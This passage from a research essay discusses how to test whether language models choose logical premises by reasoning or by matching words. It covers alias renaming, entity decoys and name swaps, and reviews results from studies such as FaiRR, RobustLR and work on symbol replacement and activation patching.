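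Sanyal and colleagues also built their own system, FaiRR, which uses separate models to choose a rule, choose the facts and write the conclusion. It answered 96.8% of the renamed queries correctly. Retraining only the rule chooser on renamed theories raised accuracy to 97.3%, retraining only the fact chooser gave 96.7%, and retraining the model that writes the conclusions raised it to 98.5%. Familiar names apparently mattered more for writing conclusions than for choosing premises. One would expect this whether the choosers followed the logic or matched words.

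### Three edits that change the overlap

**Alias renaming** changes the query to "Max is white" and adds the premise "Max is another name for Erin". P1 then no longer overlaps with the query, and the proof is one step longer.

**Entity decoys** are irrelevant facts about the query's person, such as "Erin is kind" and "Erin is tall".

**A swap** moves the query's name from a gold premise to a distractor. Exchanging the names in P1 and D1 gives "Dave is cold" and "Erin is kind". The query "Erin is white" then has no proof, so the correct answer changes from true to false or unknown.

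This is how many content words each premise shares with the query:

| Premise | Original | Consistent renaming | Alias renaming | Entity decoys | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P2, D2, D3, D5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added premises | – | – | 1 | 1 each | – |
| *Toy head's attention on P1* | 31% | 31% | 2% | 19% | 2% |

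After alias renaming, a string matcher should fail to find P1. A premise selector should still use P1 and favour it over D4. The comparison with D4 is essential because a model could look up "Max", find "Erin", and then collect every fact about Erin, including irrelevant ones.

The F1 for the whole prompt is misleading here. The alias premise is gold and contains "Max", so one round of matching still scores 0.67. Two rounds now score 0.89, up from 0.67, because they select all four gold premises and only one distractor. A researcher who reported only F1 could conclude that alias renaming made the task easier for a matcher, which is true in a sense.

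With entity decoys, a matcher should attend to P1 no more than to each irrelevant fact about Erin, while a premise selector should rank P1 above those facts. The F1 of one round of matching drops to 0.50. Attention on P1 has to be compared with attention on the decoys in the same prompt, because the added matches lower attention on P1 anyway. "Erin is kind" is a better decoy than "Erin is tall" because "kind" is the condition of D3, just as "cold" is the condition of P2. No rule mentions "tall", so a model could dismiss that fact without working out what follows from it.

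After the swap, a matcher should shift its attention from P1 to D1. It still finds three matching premises, so its answer should not change. A premise selector should change its answer and not use "Erin is kind". It might still attend to "Dave is cold", because a backward search from "white" reaches the goal "Erin is cold" and could check that sentence before rejecting it because of the name. The attention on D1 and the answer are therefore more informative than the attention on P1. A model that ignored names altogether would still answer "true".

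### Two variants of the swap

Swapping the attributes of P1 and D1 instead of the names gives the same two facts in the opposite order. P1 becomes "Erin is kind" and D1 becomes "Dave is cold". The answer changes as before, but every position in the prompt keeps its overlap with the query, so that overlap can't explain a shift in a head's attention from the query between the original prompt and this one. A change in the head's output would be weaker evidence, because a head that only matches "Erin" would now copy "kind" instead of "cold".

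Neither exchange leaves a proof, so there are no gold premises for scoring a probe. To keep a proof, a researcher can swap the names and also change P2 to "If Dave is cold then Erin is rough". The query is then true again, and its proof needs "Dave is cold", which shares no content word with the query. "Erin is kind" and "Erin is young" share the name "Erin" with the query but are irrelevant. A head that follows the name will attend more to these two facts than to the one the proof needs. This is probably the most useful of the edits for testing attention to facts, although it only works in datasets whose rules can name individuals.

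### Making sure that no new proof arises

A poorly chosen decoy can create another proof of the query. If the prompt included "Erin is rough", P3 would be enough to finish the proof without P1 and P2. A program that computes proofs can detect this by deleting one gold premise at a time. If the query becomes unprovable every time, every proof still needs all of the gold premises. After a swap meant to remove the proof, the program should confirm that no proof remains.

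The more rules there are, the greater the risk that a decoy changes which premises the proof needs. In the ProofWriter prompt with the query "Fiona is nice", the proof uses a rule that green people are young. The decoy "Fiona is young" makes that rule unnecessary, even though being young isn't enough to be nice. The old annotation would still count the rule as a gold premise.

When anything unprovable counts as false, an added fact can also break a proof that relies on its absence. The program therefore has to recompute the whole theory, not just look for rules that mention the new fact. ProofWriter's formal theories don't include aliases, but the program can change "Max" back to "Erin" before computing the proofs, as long as Max wasn't already someone else in the prompt. Consistent renaming needs a similar check, because changing Erin to Dave would merge two people and add two overlaps with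 the query.

### Changing the logic but keeping the words

*RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), a companion study to FaiRR, changed the logic of the premises instead of the names. In one theory, Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so the query "Erin is kind" is true. If the rule requires Charlie to be "tall and round", the answer becomes unknown, and if it requires "tall or round", the answer is still true. The query shares the same words with the rule in all three versions.

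T5-11B, the largest model the researchers fine-tuned, had an F1 of 0.94 on ordinary test theories but 0.61 on sets of edited ones. Three computer science students averaged 0.88 on a sample. The "unknown" label caused part of the difficulty. RoBERTa, a smaller model, scored 0.47 with that label and 0.83 when the researchers left it out of training and testing. A model that answers "true" whenever the query's words appear in a suitable rule would fail this way, but so would one that misunderstands "and".

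RobustLR also rewrites rules as their contrapositives, such as "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall". This moves "kind" from the conclusion to the condition, but the rule still supports the query. T5-11B scored 0.76 on these theories. Contrapositives complicate tests of whether a head distinguishes conditions from conclusions, so the simplest option is to leave negated rules out.

These models are old, and both studies graded answers or written proofs, so they don't show which premises the models' heads found.

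### Replacing symbols in mathematical proofs

The problem arises naturally in mathematics, because a theorem and its proof usually share variable names. In *BERT is not The Count*, Li, Ziser and colleagues (2023) trained models to match theorems with their proofs and then changed the symbols only in the proofs. One edit permuted the shared symbols, turning aₙ = aₙ₋₁ + aₙ₋₂ into nₐ = nₐ₋₁ + nₐ₋₂. Another replaced them all with new ones.

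These are the results for a BERT model trained on unaltered pairs. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100 points if the right proof comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on.

| Symbols in the test proofs | Random split | No paper in both training and test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.7 | 67.6 |
| Permuted | 69.6 | 59.5 |
| All replaced | 29.7 | 7.1 |

Permuting the symbols, which gives them the wrong roles but keeps them shared, reduced the model's performance fairly little. Performance collapsed when the symbols were replaced, which removes the overlap but keeps their roles within the proof. We would expect this from a system that relies on matching symbols.

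The BERT model wasn't only counting shared symbols, however. A simple TF-IDF matcher scored between 11.4 and 29.8. When Li and colleagues trained the BERT model on proofs with replaced symbols, it scored 54.6 on such proofs in the stricter split, so it could learn to use other information. Some drop in score is also reasonable, because letters such as P for probability carry meaning that the replacement destroys, and unlike alias renaming, the edit doesn't state which new symbol stands for which old one.

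### Names that contradict their descriptions

Swaps have produced particularly clear results in a task that involves no deduction. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a small model that reads a text and a question and chooses among several options. Each option has a name and a description that is supposed to define it, for example a department called "billing" and a sentence about what it handles.

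When the researchers replaced the names with letters, the accuracy of their fine-tuned version of Laya fell only slightly, from 86.4% to 85.3%, so the model could use the descriptions when the names didn't help. But it relied more on the names when the two cues conflicted. After the researchers moved each name onto another option's description, the model chose the option with the right name in 58.8% of the 951 questions and the option with the right description in only 33.1%. The test with letters couldn't show this because it left the description as the only useful cue.

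Training with randomised names cut name-following from 58.8% to 10.9%. Some of the extra training examples used letters, numbers or random strings as names, and others put familiar names on the wrong descriptions. When Khan and colleagues tried these separately, neutral names left name-following at 51.6%, while misplaced names reduced it to 6.8%. The benefit carried over only partly to sets of options absent from fine-tuning, where name-following in a separate pair of models was 68.2% without randomised names and 27.3% with them.

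The randomised training didn't stop the model from using names. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. When the researchers blocked attention from these markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 of 28 in the name-randomised model, name-following rose from 11.2% to 55.9% on a sample of 320 questions. The descriptions had evidently been outweighing the names. If the same happens in deduction, a model could answer every swapped query correctly and still contain heads that match the query's name.

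In the model trained without randomised names, a head's attention to names was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the effect of disabling that head. No single head accounted for more than 8.8 points of name-following, but blocking the links from markers to names across four layers cut name-following from 66.9% to 16.2% without lowering accuracy on the unaltered questions.

### Sorting heads by what changes their effect

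Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used prompt edits and activation patching to study everyday causal reasoning. One of their scenarios begins "The painting is North of Ali". Changing "painting" to "mountain" shouldn't affect the answer, but changing "North" to "South" should. They patched each attention head's activations from the edited prompts into the original and called the head content-sensitive or abstraction-sensitive, depending on which kind of edit changed the model's output more.

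In Gemma 4 12B, the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers. Disabling them reduced the similarity between the model's answers and people's more than disabling abstraction-sensitive heads did. This doesn't settle how models handle formal deduction, where a useful head may need to respond to both names and logic.

The method could still be adapted to the running example. Consistent renaming would be the edit that shouldn't matter, and exchanging the attributes of P1 and D1 would be the edit that should. Unlike changing "North" to "South", the exchange introduces no new word, so a head that responds to it must be responding to how the prompt combines its words. That could still be a simple lookup of what the prompt says about Erin, so calling the head "abstraction-sensitive" would require a further test, such as a reversed rule.

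### Costs of changing names

A new name may have a different number of tokens from the old one. This matters because longer repeats attract more attention, averages over a premise's tokens change with its length, and patching is difficult when the two prompts no longer line up. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, only 86% of the new names had as many tokens as the names they replaced, and the researchers could patch only those. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoids the problem by using only names that are a single token in every model tested.

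Mueller and colleagues also point out that what patching measures depends largely on the altered prompt. If the altered prompt replaces a name with a random new one, the experiment measures how the model chooses the right person over someone the original prompt doesn't mention. Swapping the names keeps both people in the prompt, which is closer to the choice between P1 and a decoy.

Rare names can cause errors unrelated to premise selection. Drawing old and new names from the same pool helps, as does using each name in both roles, so that half of the items have Max in the question and Erin as the alias, and the other half have the reverse.

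The alias sentence also makes the prompt longer. To control for this, both versions can include the sentence and differ only in the name used in the query. With nine premises, the toy head gives P1 24% of its attention when the query uses "Erin" and 2% when it uses "Max". If the premises come first, any difference must arise while the model processes the query.

The position of the alias sentence affects where evidence of premise selection would appear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that models gather information about linked items at the last of those items. If the facts come before "Max is another name for Erin", the model could therefore gather "cold" from P1 at the final "Erin" before the query begins. The query could then obtain "cold" from the alias sentence without attending to P1. This would look like a failure to select P1 unless the researcher also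 recorded attention from the alias sentence to the facts. If the alias comes before the facts, the hidden states at P1 could already contain the information that Erin is Max.

Alias renaming also lengthens the proof, so accuracy may fall because the problem is harder. A fair comparison would add one ordinary step to the original proof. Some systems, including ProofWriter's iterative version and FaiRR, would fail because they finish by searching their conclusions for the query's exact words. If Max is an alias for Erin, they could correctly derive "Erin is white" and still answer "unknown" to "Max is white".

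Other models may handle the alias easily. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs that assign each variable either a number or another variable. To find a variable's value, the model had to follow up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant chains. Early in training it output random numbers, then it tended to use assignments near the start of the program, and eventually it learned to follow the chains. A model that can do this should also be able to resolve an alias, which adds one more lookup.

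Alias renaming therefore works best together with entity decoys. A model that resolves "Max" to "Erin" and then retrieves everything about her will attend equally to "Erin is cold", "Erin is young" and "Erin is kind". A model that attends clearly more to "Erin is cold" must be using something besides the name, most likely the link from "cold" to the rules that lead to "white". A program that follows chains of shared words would also select "Erin is cold", so the prompts should include versions with one of those rules reversed.
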